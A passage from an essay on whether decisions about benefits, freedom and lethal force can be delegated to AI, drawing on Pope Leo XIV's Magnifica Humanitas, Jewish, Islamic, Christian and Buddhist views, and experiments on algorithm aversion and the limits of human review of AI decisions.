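Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, discusses civilian decisions and killing in separate chapters. Sections 102 to 105 concern decisions about jobs, credit, public services and a person's reputation, so they would cover the benefits case. Leo warns against fully delegating these decisions to machines, which in his view lack mercy, forgiveness and "the hope that people are able to change", a phrase he takes from Francis. He also objects to letting an algorithm select who is worthy when nobody takes responsibility for the judgment. A more sympathetic letter from the agent would not satisfy him, because he points out that machines can simulate empathy.

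These sections stop short of a ban. Leo wants people to be able to find out who must justify a decision, to challenge it, and to get a remedy for any harm. A city could probably meet those demands by having a responsible official and a proper appeal, while its agent still decided all 10,000 claims. Leo doesn't say how much human involvement it would take for the delegation to no longer be full.

Section 198 is much stricter. Leo XIV responds to the suggestion that machines could distinguish right from wrong more consistently than humans do. He says moral judgment is more than calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". His reason does not depend on error rates, so he is describing non-delegable decisions in the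 full sense.

Section 199 sets three criteria for war. People must be able to identify and verify who is responsible, from the designers to those who use the weapon. Speed must not be the main consideration in irreversible decisions. Whoever selects targets must protect civilians and distinguish them from fighters. Section 200 adds that armies must be able to reconstruct how they reached a decision, and that lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The speed criterion goes beyond Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions. An operator with ten seconds to approve a target would probably fail it even if she understood the software perfectly.

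In section 198, Leo also endorses building "values and sound judgment" into AI systems as far as possible. This is compatible with the ban, since a well-behaved machine is safer even if it is never allowed to decide to kill. But if engineers can give a machine sound judgment, Leo needs to explain what it still lacks. In section 107, he separately argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few companies choose the values and nobody else can debate them, an objection that would apply even to a machine with a conscience.

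### Does "irreversible" reach civilian decisions?

Section 198 is in a chapter on war, under a heading about weapons, and the next section refers to irreversible decisions made "in the context of war". A cautious reader would therefore limit the ban to armies. But Leo's reason for the ban concerns moral judgment in general, and it applies equally to a court that places a child for adoption against her parents' wishes.

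His later speeches support the wider reading but don't settle the matter. Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, told experts in public administration on 28 August that entrusting "decisions concerning human life" to machines is one of today's serious problems. That audience suggests he didn't mean only decisions in warfare, but he gave no examples.

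He was more specific on 30 October, when he addressed AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) said that certain decisions must never be delegated, and cited sections 198 to 200 for decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Decisions about freedom would include prison, detention and probably deportation. One of his examples was a person whose name is entered in a border-control database. Another example differs between languages. The Italian text mentions a list of suspects, which may make readers think of the police, while the English wording in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* is "target list", which may suggest an air strike.

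Leo's speech first says that certain decisions must never be delegated, then asks that they remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". The second requirement is less strict, because an official could oversee a machine that makes the decisions. The Italian word for "oversight", *controllo*, can mean either control or checking, so it doesn't settle whether a human must make them.

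It is also unclear whether stopping someone's income is irreversible. The city can repay the money with interest, but it can't return the flat that the claimant lost in January. Almost every decision has some effect that nobody can undo, so if all such effects counted, the ban would cover nearly everything. If it covered only decisions that no authority could formally reverse, it would leave out a ten-year prison sentence, because a court can still quash the conviction in the ninth year.

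A sensible reader of section 198 would ask whether a later correction could restore most of what the person had lost. On that reading, the city could satisfy the section by continuing to pay claimants until their appeals were over. The machine would still make the decision, but a person could step in before it did irreversible harm.

One reason to single out irreversible decisions is that nobody can correct the mistakes, but this reason weakens as machines improve. Catholic teaching suggests another reason, which is that some irreversible decisions take away a person's chance of redemption. When Francis changed the Catechism in 2018 to reject the death penalty in all cases, part of the explanation was that modern prisons can protect the public without depriving the guilty of that chance. This applies even to people who were correctly convicted. But it also forbids human judges to order executions,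 so it restricts what the state may do rather than who may decide. Leo therefore needs his claim about conscience to explain why a human must decide.

### The image of God and conscience

According to Genesis, God created human beings in his image. Theologian Noreen Herzfeld's *In Our Image* (2002) sorts interpretations of this by whether they locate the image in an ability such as reason, in the task of ruling the earth on God's behalf, or in relationships with God and other people. If the image were only reason, a machine that was clever enough might seem to share it.

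Leo XIV largely avoids this difficulty by writing that human dignity is a gift from God and does not depend on anyone's abilities. He distinguishes an "ontological dignity", which a person has simply because she exists, from the dignity of her conduct, her living conditions and her sense of her own worth, all of which can rise or fall. The dignity argument relies on ontological dignity, since it is the kind that is inherent.

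If the claimant is made in the image of God, the city has a reason to take her seriously, but this does not show who should decide her case. Someone who believed in her infinite worth might well want the city to use whatever makes the fewest mistakes about her.

In Catholic teaching, conscience is a judgment of reason about whether a particular act is right, and a person answers to God for following or ignoring it. Pope Leo XIV writes that AI has no conscience because it does not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. It also has no body, does not feel joy or pain, and does not grow through mistakes and forgiveness.

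He seems more certain of this than he should be. In the previous section, he warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that even its designers have a limited understanding of how it works. This makes it hard to be sure what AI systems lack now, and even harder to be sure what they will always lack.

A believer could add that only humans have souls. Alan Turing replied to that argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that it seemed to limit God's power, since God could presumably give a machine a soul if he wished. A Catholic can fairly answer that this possibility is no evidence that God has done so. But then the claim that no machine has a soul rests on religious tradition, and no test of a machine could support it for someone outside that tradition.

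Anne Foerst, a Lutheran theologian who worked with robot builders at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a more awkward objection in *God in the Machine* (2004). She argued that being made in God's image depends on God's relationship with us, not on our abilities, and so she was open to the idea that robots could one day belong to a community of persons. Leo also holds that dignity does not depend on abilities, so he can't rule out dignity for a machine just because it lacks certain abilities. He can still say that a judge needs a conscience, even though being a person is enough to be a defendant.

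### Mercy

Thomas Aquinas held that mercy is in a sense the fullness of justice and does not destroy it. A creditor who forgives a debt, for instance, gives up something that belongs to him and wrongs nobody. Popes Francis and Leo add the hope that people can change, which is a reason not to treat someone's record as a complete guide to her future.

Francis went too far in saying that a machine cannot take change into account. A model can learn that most offenders commit fewer crimes as they age, and the city's agent stopped the claimant's payments because she had changed. But hope differs from a forecast. A parole board that hopes a man will change might release him even though he will probably reoffend, partly because being trusted could help him stop. If a machine denies him parole because of the forecast, he never gets the chance to prove it wrong.

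Religious law has long connected mercy with a judge's experience. The Talmud bars very old men and men without children from courts that try capital cases, and one rabbi adds anyone who is cruel. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that an old man has forgotten the pain of raising children and so lacks compassion. This reasoning is an early version of Leo's complaint that machines do not know love or responsibility "from within". But the link between experience and mercy is weaker than the rule implies, since many childless people are merciful and many parents are not.

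The Bible also contains mercy by rule. Deuteronomy tells creditors to cancel debts every seventh year without asking who deserves it, and a bank's computer could cancel them overnight. Such a rule needs a merciful person to make it but not to apply it. Leo XIV may partly agree, since he describes compassion, mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions". On this view, a council that continued every claimant's payments through the winter would show more mercy than an officer who could only apply the medical test.

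A rule can't provide mercy in a case that nobody foresaw. The city could provide it by letting an official make exceptions when a claimant asks, without having officers decide every claim. A claimant doesn't need mercy when a claim is approved, so this argument would let the agent approve claims alone and require a person's involvement only before a denial. California's law on health insurance works this way, though its sponsors were mainly concerned about mistakes.

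### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest competent level, so that a higher authority does not take over what individuals, families or local bodies can do for themselves. Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, with the growing power of the state in mind. Leo XIV applies it to technology companies, which in his view now form the highest level because they set the conditions for everyone else's work and access to services. He asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms and ways to appeal. He also wants communities to be able to make and correct choices themselves, instead of only overseeing systems after others have set the standards.

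A week before he spoke to the administration experts, Leo XIV (2026) said in *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* that oversight can work at local, national and international levels. He called it a "subtle form of domination" when algorithms decide who is seen and who remains invisible. *Antiqua et Nova* had already appealed to the principle of subsidiarity, asking users, families and civil society to respond to AI as its effects become clear.

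Suppose the city rents its agent from a foreign company, which decides how much weight to give a specialist's report. Subsidiarity counts against this arrangement, and also against a national ministry whose officers decide every claim in the capital by rules that local residents can't influence. A city that ran its own system and let disabled residents help write the rules might satisfy the principle better than the ministry, even if a machine made every decision. So subsidiarity offers considerable guidance on who should control the agent but doesn't require a human to decide each case.

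It does offer a partial reply to people who care only about accuracy. A lower body must be competent but need not be the best available. Parents may choose their child's school even if a ministry would choose better, and anyone who accepts this already accepts somewhat worse results so that people can run their own lives. The reply is less persuasive in the claimant's case, because she has no more control over her life when a city officer stops her money than when the agent does.

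### Judaism and Islam

The fullest Jewish legal opinion is Rabbi Daniel Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, which the Conservative movement's law committee approved in 2019. Nevins holds people responsible for what their machines do and wants humans to keep control over decisions to kill. He also denies that a machine can fulfil a religious commandment on someone's behalf. This view has support in an old principle of Jewish law that only a person under a duty can perform it for others.

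Being under commandment is a more reliable basis for distinguishing people from machines than intelligence or speech. In a story in the Talmud, the scholar Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him and, when the man cannot answer, tells him to return to dust. A language model would have answered fluently, but it would not be under any commandment.

Islamic tradition also holds judges answerable to God for how they judge. In a well-known saying attributed to Muhammad, a judge who knows the truth and follows it goes to paradise, while one who knows it but rules unjustly and one who rules in ignorance both go to hell. On its face, this condemns an ignorant judge even if his ruling is right. Another saying promises a judge who does his best two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong. The sayings value the judge's knowledge and effort separately from the result,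 and a machine cannot earn the reward or fear the punishment. Like the Kerala courts' policy, however, they concern the judge's responsibility more than what the litigant is owed.

Modern Muslim institutions have focused particularly on fatwas, which are usually non-binding legal opinions. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa body, hosted an international conference on muftis and AI in August 2025. It holds that software may help a mufti but not replace him. Dubai's religious affairs department has been more permissive, and in 2019 it launched an automated service that answers common questions about prayer. The two positions are compatible if a correct answer is enough for routine questions but someone asking about her divorce needs a person who understands her circumstances.

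### Other Christians and Buddhists

In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories welcome AI that informs moral decisions, but deny that people can ever hand over their moral responsibility to it, because God will judge only humans. They accept that AI may save lives in war, and they require "human oversight or review" of lethal action. This requirement is more permissive than Leo's position, since a review might come after the machine has chosen the target. They also rely on just war theory, which Leo calls outdated.

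Orthodox Christians have produced less on the subject. *For the Life of the World* (2020), a statement of social teaching from the Patriarchate of Constantinople, discusses modern technology but does not list decisions that machines may not make. Orthodox theologians often distinguish the image of God, which everyone has, from his likeness, into which people must grow. This distinction is a firmer basis for hoping that people can change than general optimism about human nature, because no one can tell from a person's record what God may yet make of her. Many Orthodox and Protestant churches belong to the World Council of Churches, which supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

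Buddhists can't appeal to a creator's image, and most deny that anyone has a permanent soul. In an early text the Buddha identifies karma with intention, and monastic law treats a monk who orders a killing as a killer, so a commander could hardly escape responsibility by launching a machine. But this reasoning doesn't exclude machines from moral life forever. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argues in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) that engineers should aim for ethical as well as technical excellence, and he imagines machines that eventually attain something like enlightenment. The compassion of such a machine might make it a better judge than most people, though Leo would regard that compassion as an imitation.

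Religious leaders have found it easier to agree on general principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. Signatories commit to transparency and to ensuring that someone is responsible for what a machine does. The Call does not reserve any decision for humans, and companies that sell decision-making software might not have signed it if it had.

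### Which premises need faith?

Leo thinks people of any religion or none can accept much of his teaching. He cites Francis's view that people can discover universal values by reasoning about human nature, and he praises the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kant offers a secular counterpart to the teaching that all persons have equal worth. Subsidiarity has been part of European Union law since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez defend mercy without mentioning God. A non-believer can also accept that today's machines have no conscience.

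Faith makes more difference to the claim that machines will never have a conscience. An atheist who thinks that conscience depends on certain capacities must allow that a machine might acquire them, whereas a believer may hold that God gives conscience only to humans. Faith also adds a kind of accountability that no human institution can provide. If the officer must answer to God for how she treated the claimant, she has a reason to consider the case properly even if nobody complains. Without appealing to God, Susienka has to explain why it matters that someone bore the weight of a decision when no one will ever find out.

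Some secular philosophers also reject the premise about human worth. Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that giving a being special status merely because it is human is a prejudice, which he calls speciesism, and that what matters is whether it can suffer and what it wants. Singer could still object to a machine that ignores a sick woman's interests, but not to one that serves them better than an officer would. Leo would reply that Singer's approach makes people's value depend on what they can do, which is dangerous for anyone who is very ill or disabled. That is a serious worry about how the city ranks its claimants, but it also applies when a human does the ranking.

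DailyAI objected on more practical grounds that Francis's call for a ban on autonomous weapons had probably come too late, because armies were already using AI weapons in Ukraine and the Middle East. Widespread use makes a ban harder to negotiate, but most states agreed to give up landmines even after armies had laid millions of them.

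## How do people react to being judged by machines?

Experiments suggest that many people share Leo's unease about machines as judges. When a machine and a human make the same decision, people usually rate the machine's as less fair or less acceptable. The size of the difference depends on how researchers ask, and much of it may have little to do with dignity.

### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

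In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or freezing a bank account. One participant objected that a decision was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Others complained that nobody could negotiate with the system, or that the applicant was not one of the people in the data. Susienka makes much the same complaint when she asks for a judgment about her case instead of a report about people like her.

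Only one person made the remark in the title, and other participants were more relaxed. Some thought a refusal was fair if the explanation showed applicants what they could do differently, such as ask for a smaller loan. Another participant found it hard to call a computer unfair when it only does what someone told it to do.

Binns and colleagues also ran two online experiments, with 325 and 65 people. The style of explanation affected ratings mainly when the same person saw several styles and could compare them. The ratings are weak evidence about dignity because the researchers left out standard questions about personal treatment that people found hard to apply to a computer. The experiments also had no comparison group in which a human made the decisions, which matters because a bank clerk using a scorecard can also reduce someone to a percentage.

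### Machines and moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, did compare humans with machines, using online participants from the United States and Canada. In one study, about 240 people read that either an expert committee or a supercomputer decided which prisoners got parole. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The committee averaged 3.42 and the computer 1.80. Psychologists often report such a gap as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the averages by the typical spread of individual answers:

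d = (3.42 − 1.80) ÷ 1.01 ≈ 1.6

By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. The gap was just as large for life-and-death decisions by self-driving cars.

Participants may have assumed that the computer would decide badly, so Bigman and Gray told other groups the outcome. In one story, a car has injured a boy and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to go ahead with a risky operation, which saves him from paralysis. People still preferred the doctor to have made the decision (d = 0.62).

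A variation on this story tested how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Most people therefore behaved as if they held the moderate version of the view, that a human decision matters but a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh it. The other 28% chose the doctor even though that meant 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 decisions. Some of them may believe in something like an absolute ban, though others may just have doubted the figures.

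Accuracy had much less influence when people could not compare the doctor with the computer. When each participant rated only one of them, raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no significant difference. The claimant in the benefits case is in a similar position, since she gets one letter from one decision-maker. Telling her that the agent makes fewer errors than officers do might reassure her less than the city hopes.

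Participants thought the machines were worse than people at thinking and much worse at feeling, and these beliefs statistically explained much of the aversion. This fits Susienka's and Leo's claims about what machines lack. Bigman and Gray then gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, but this did not make it significantly more acceptable. Participants rated its capacity for feeling at 1.95 out of 5, so most evidently didn't believe the description.

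### Dignity in medical decisions

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, examined dignity more directly by comparing how people perceive human and AI decisions in diagnosis and in the allocation of medical resources. In The Medical Republic's *Dignity over data*, Formosa reported that people saw humans as the appropriate decision-makers and AI as dehumanising, even when the outcome was identical. People also wanted both doctors and machines to base decisions on data, and disliked it when data was missing.

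If people find AI dehumanising in diagnosis as well as allocation, the feeling applies to more decisions than most defenders of the dignity argument would like. Tasioulas, for example, cites diagnosis as a decision where accuracy may be all that matters. Either he is wrong about diagnosis, or feeling dehumanised is a poor guide to which decisions are non-delegable.

Some of the discomfort may be about the kind of moral reasoning people expect from a machine. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants expected AI advisers to give more weight than human ones to the best overall result, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. A city could change how its agent reasons, so this distrust is not an objection to machines as such.

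### Do a hearing and clear reasons help?

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether better procedures would make machine judges seem fairer. They gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who unsuccessfully sought a refund for a camera, bail before a drug trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. They randomly varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the judge had reached the decision. They then repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

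| Effect on perceived fairness (scale of 1 to 7) | 1,710 people, three stories | 5,086 people, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the larger experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness about as much as using an algorithm lowered it. An algorithm that offered both would seem roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But the same improvements helped human judges about as much, so a human judge who offered both would still seem fairer. *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, by Henning and Langenbach, likewise found with 4,250 participants that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer whether a person or a machine decided. For a benefits office that has never offered hearings, though, it is realistic to compare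 an algorithm that offers them with human officials who don't.

At his hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Darwall would probably not say that anyone had heard John, but the hearing still raised the ratings. Chen and colleagues also explored why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy and thoroughness seemed to matter more than a belief that it could not understand John or give him a voice. If so, many of these participants were making the ordinary objection that machines make mistakes, and would drop it once they trusted the machine to get things right.

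The gap was 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence and 0.35 for the camera. The dignity argument would predict a larger gap for the graver decision, but the difference between the two gaps is small enough to be due to chance.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments, with 7,651 people, that added a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. This closed the gap in perceived fairness overall, even when the human barely looked at the case. The paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system seem legitimate. The result is also a problem for using perceived fairness to measure respect. On Susienka's view, a defendant whose judge glanced at a screen and signed has not received the respect he was owed, but the public apparently considers the process fair.

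### What would people hand over?

People who dislike machines as judges may still be happy to use them as assistants. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Participants considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and said how much of each they would want an AI agent to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, but mental health and emotional support was near the bottom at 1.51, which fits Weizenbaum's objection to computer psychotherapy. In that area, 10% of answers were "all of it", but 32% were "none", compared with 16% across all areas.

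Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while a human stays involved or has the final say. The written answers give stronger evidence for wanting involvement than for wanting the final say. About two-thirds asked the AI to help or work alongside them, but only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to approve or override what it did, though others may have taken that right for granted. People who worried more that automation would make their lives less fulfilling also wanted less of it, but the effect was small. Their worry is close to Susienka's concern about those who delegate.

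People in the survey answered questions about handing over their own tasks, so their answers don't show how they would feel if a city used an agent to make decisions about them. A traveller can cancel the flight her agent booked and stop using the agent, but the claimant can't cancel the decision made by the city's agent or opt out of dealing with it.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in Singapore where 15 people aged 40 and over trained an AI agent to speak for them if they became too ill to decide for themselves. For each of five situations, they chose whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stopped. They then saw the agent's recommendation, and said they agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases.

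That figure overstates how well the agent represented participants. In nine of the 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and changed their mind after reading the agent's reasoning. The agent matched people's original choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. An agent that makes a patient think again may help her while she can still speak, but one that argues well for the wrong choice is dangerous when she no longer can.

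Participants imagined several roles for such an agent, including a legal proxy that would defend their wishes against relatives and a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. So at least some people will consider giving an agent a part in a life-and-death decision if it acts on their behalf and follows their values. The study had 15 participants and no human proxies for comparison, so it can't show how common this attitude is.

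### Who might prefer a machine?

Six of those 15 people could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. If an AI agent doesn't decide for someone in that position, a stranger may have to.

Others might prefer a machine because they expect people to treat them badly. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 that law might seem more impartial if computers replaced judges, whom part of the public suspects of prejudice. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) cites a 2023 paper by Noah Castelo titled *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion*. This makes sense, because a machine that cannot profit from its decisions is more attractive when officials expect bribes.

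Not everyone who has reason to fear prejudice feels this way. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding a human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals, who still saw a human judge working without the algorithm as fairer. They may have had cases like COMPAS in mind, where the algorithm itself seemed biased.

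### Is the aversion fading?

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese suggests that calls for a right to a human decision could eventually give way to calls for a right to a machine's. He builds on Huq's prediction that what seems dehumanising today will strike our children as "merely sensible and mundane". Coglianese's examples include eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return to eBay than customers who never had a dispute. But people who buy and sell a lot on eBay are both more likely to have a dispute and more likely to return, so the comparison doesn't show that users liked the system. The stakes in an eBay dispute are also much lower than in a decision about a prison sentence.

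The experiments don't yet show a clear trend in attitudes over time. For the bail story, the gap was about 0.41 in September 2020 and 0.58 six months later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect a real change, researchers would need to ask large, similar samples the same questions over many years. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Familiarity may have reduced their reluctance, or people who were less reluctant may have tried AI sooner.

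### From preference to principle

If most claimants told the city that the agent's letters humiliated them, the city would have a reason to prevent that harm even if the letters wronged nobody. Their humiliation would also be evidence of what the letters mean in that society, which matters if, as Hellman thinks, an act can be wrong because of what it expresses. But people can feel insulted without being wronged. Many patients once objected to having a woman as their doctor, and their discomfort didn't give them a right to a male doctor. People can also be content when someone has wronged them, like a patient who likes her doctor and doesn't know that he sells her records.

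Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that moral qualms about algorithms might be a heuristic, a rule of thumb that is often useful but sometimes misleads. Even if they are right, this would not refute the dignity argument. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that people respond partly to a machine's lack of feeling. That may well be a real difference between a machine and a human judge, and philosophers disagree about whether it matters morally.

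Surveys are more useful for testing claims about effects, such as Weizenbaum's fear that machine therapy would change how patients see themselves. People obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so a court that seems unfair may lose some of its authority even if its rulings are correct. The existing evidence on such effects has a weakness, because most of these participants were judging someone else's imaginary case and had not lost an income themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe add that most research on algorithm aversion comes from Western countries, especially the United States.

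If Coglianese is right, and most claimants in 2050 prefer the agent, some versions of the dignity argument would weaken, including Sparrow's, which depends partly on convention. A waivable right to a human decision would still exist, but most people would waive it. The city might then close the office because so few people used it, leaving those who still wanted a human officer without one.

If people came to trust machines to judge them, the right to respond, which Martini and Nink draw from the object formula, would still apply. A claimant whose file contains another patient's report needs a way to correct it, however much she likes machines. Susienka's argument about moral weight would also hold, since it depends on what the judge does, not on how the defendant feels. It would lose some support if people's intuitions changed, but they might still condemn the judge who spends a hearing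 planning her holiday, because that case involves no machine. Susienka's worry about those who delegate would become more urgent, because people who were glad to hand decisions over would have little reason to stay in practice at making them.

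## Is human review enough?

Chen and colleagues found that people see an algorithm's decision as fairer when a human reviews it, even if the reviewer barely looks at the case. Suppose the city therefore hires officers to approve every decision its benefits agent makes. Claimants would probably feel better about their letters, but whether anyone had really decided their cases would depend on what the officers did before clicking "approve".

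### When is an approval a decision?

An officer who approves stopping a claimant's payments has made that decision, in the sense the dignity argument requires, only if she would have refused if there had been good reason to, and takes responsibility for the result. So she needs time to read the file and information that doesn't all come from the agent. If she sees only the agent's summary of a medical report, she can't notice that the report belongs to someone else. She also needs the competence to judge the evidence and the authority to disagree. Finally, if the claimant asks who stopped the payments, the officer should be willing to say that she did and able to explain why.

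Regulators ask for most of this. In May, the data-protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions published a checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper concludes from it that a reviewer needs authority, competence, independence, time and information. Under Dutch guidance from 2025, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must also consider all relevant factors, including any the algorithm left out. The condition that matters most to Susienka, willingness to take responsibility for the result, is harder to regulate.

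A reviewer can have the formal authority to overrule a program and still find it hard to do so. Avola is a program that advises caseworkers on benefit claims, and the public register of algorithms emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a participant from a civil-society group pointed out that the register can't show whether caseworkers are short of time, or whether they have to justify any departure from Avola's advice in a report that quality-assurance staff then check.

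Even a little extra effort seems to discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took more work. One remedy, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to make reviewers write down their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

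### What reviewers achieve

The best-known critique of human review is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green concluded that most of the evidence was against all three approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as they should have. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

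Green mentions some evidence in favor of human review, a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he also points out that governments usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, a problem that better training is unlikely to fix.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for the city. The agent makes 300 errors in 10,000 claims. Suppose the reviewing officers catch half of them, but also wrongly reverse 2% of its 9,700 correct decisions:

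errors after review = 150 missed + 194 introduced = 344

The officers have corrected 150 mistakes but still left claimants slightly worse off overall. When officers catch half of the mistakes, review improves accuracy only if they wrongly reverse fewer than about 1.5% of the correct decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found a similar pattern when they pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a measure close to Cohen's d), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When the human was stronger, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

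In one of the experiments, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. On this evidence, officers reviewing the agent would probably make fewer errors than officers working alone, but more than the agent working alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, though, and their results varied widely.

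### Experiments with newer models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the benefits case. The researchers gave 45 difficult questions about food assistance rules to 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles, who help people apply but don't decide claims. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. Others saw suggestions that they took to be a chatbot's, and the researchers varied how many were correct. When at least 96% of the suggestions were correct, caseworkers got about 76% of the questions right.

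That is a large improvement, but the caseworkers would have done much better by copying every answer. They scored only 65% on the hardest questions even when all the suggestions were correct, which means they rejected good advice where they most needed it. They also followed bad advice on easy questions they would have answered well alone, where a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

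Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, as about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%.

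Experience helps reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly when it was wrong. In both studies the machine was wrong far more often than the city's agent is. An officer who meets one mistake in every 33 files has less reason to stay alert, so she may do worse.

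The rate at which reviewers disagree with an AI is a poor measure of how well they review it. Some of the guidance Green examined suggests that people who agree too often are not really deciding, but a perfect reviewer of the city's agent would overrule it in only 3% of cases. Frequent disagreement is also little evidence of good review. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. They followed the advice only 55% of the time, but they followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

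### When review works

Courts in Los Angeles provide the best counter-evidence, although they also show how little a human decision can involve. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for judgment by default. Staff at the county's Superior Court check as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each, checking a file that averages 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 92 requests and found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Humans at the court had granted all 92 without any help from AI.

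Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that marks whether each requirement is satisfied and highlights the lines in the file that support its answer. In a test with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those who did not, and they caught most of its mistakes. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, though that difference may be due to chance.

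The students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, which court staff don't have. Even so, the design probably explains much of the success. A reviewer can check a highlighted date in seconds, but checking a bare risk score requires redoing the work behind it. If the city's agent had shown the officer the top of the March report, with the patient's date of birth beside the claimant's, she would very likely have noticed that the report belonged to another patient.

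### An arrest in Detroit

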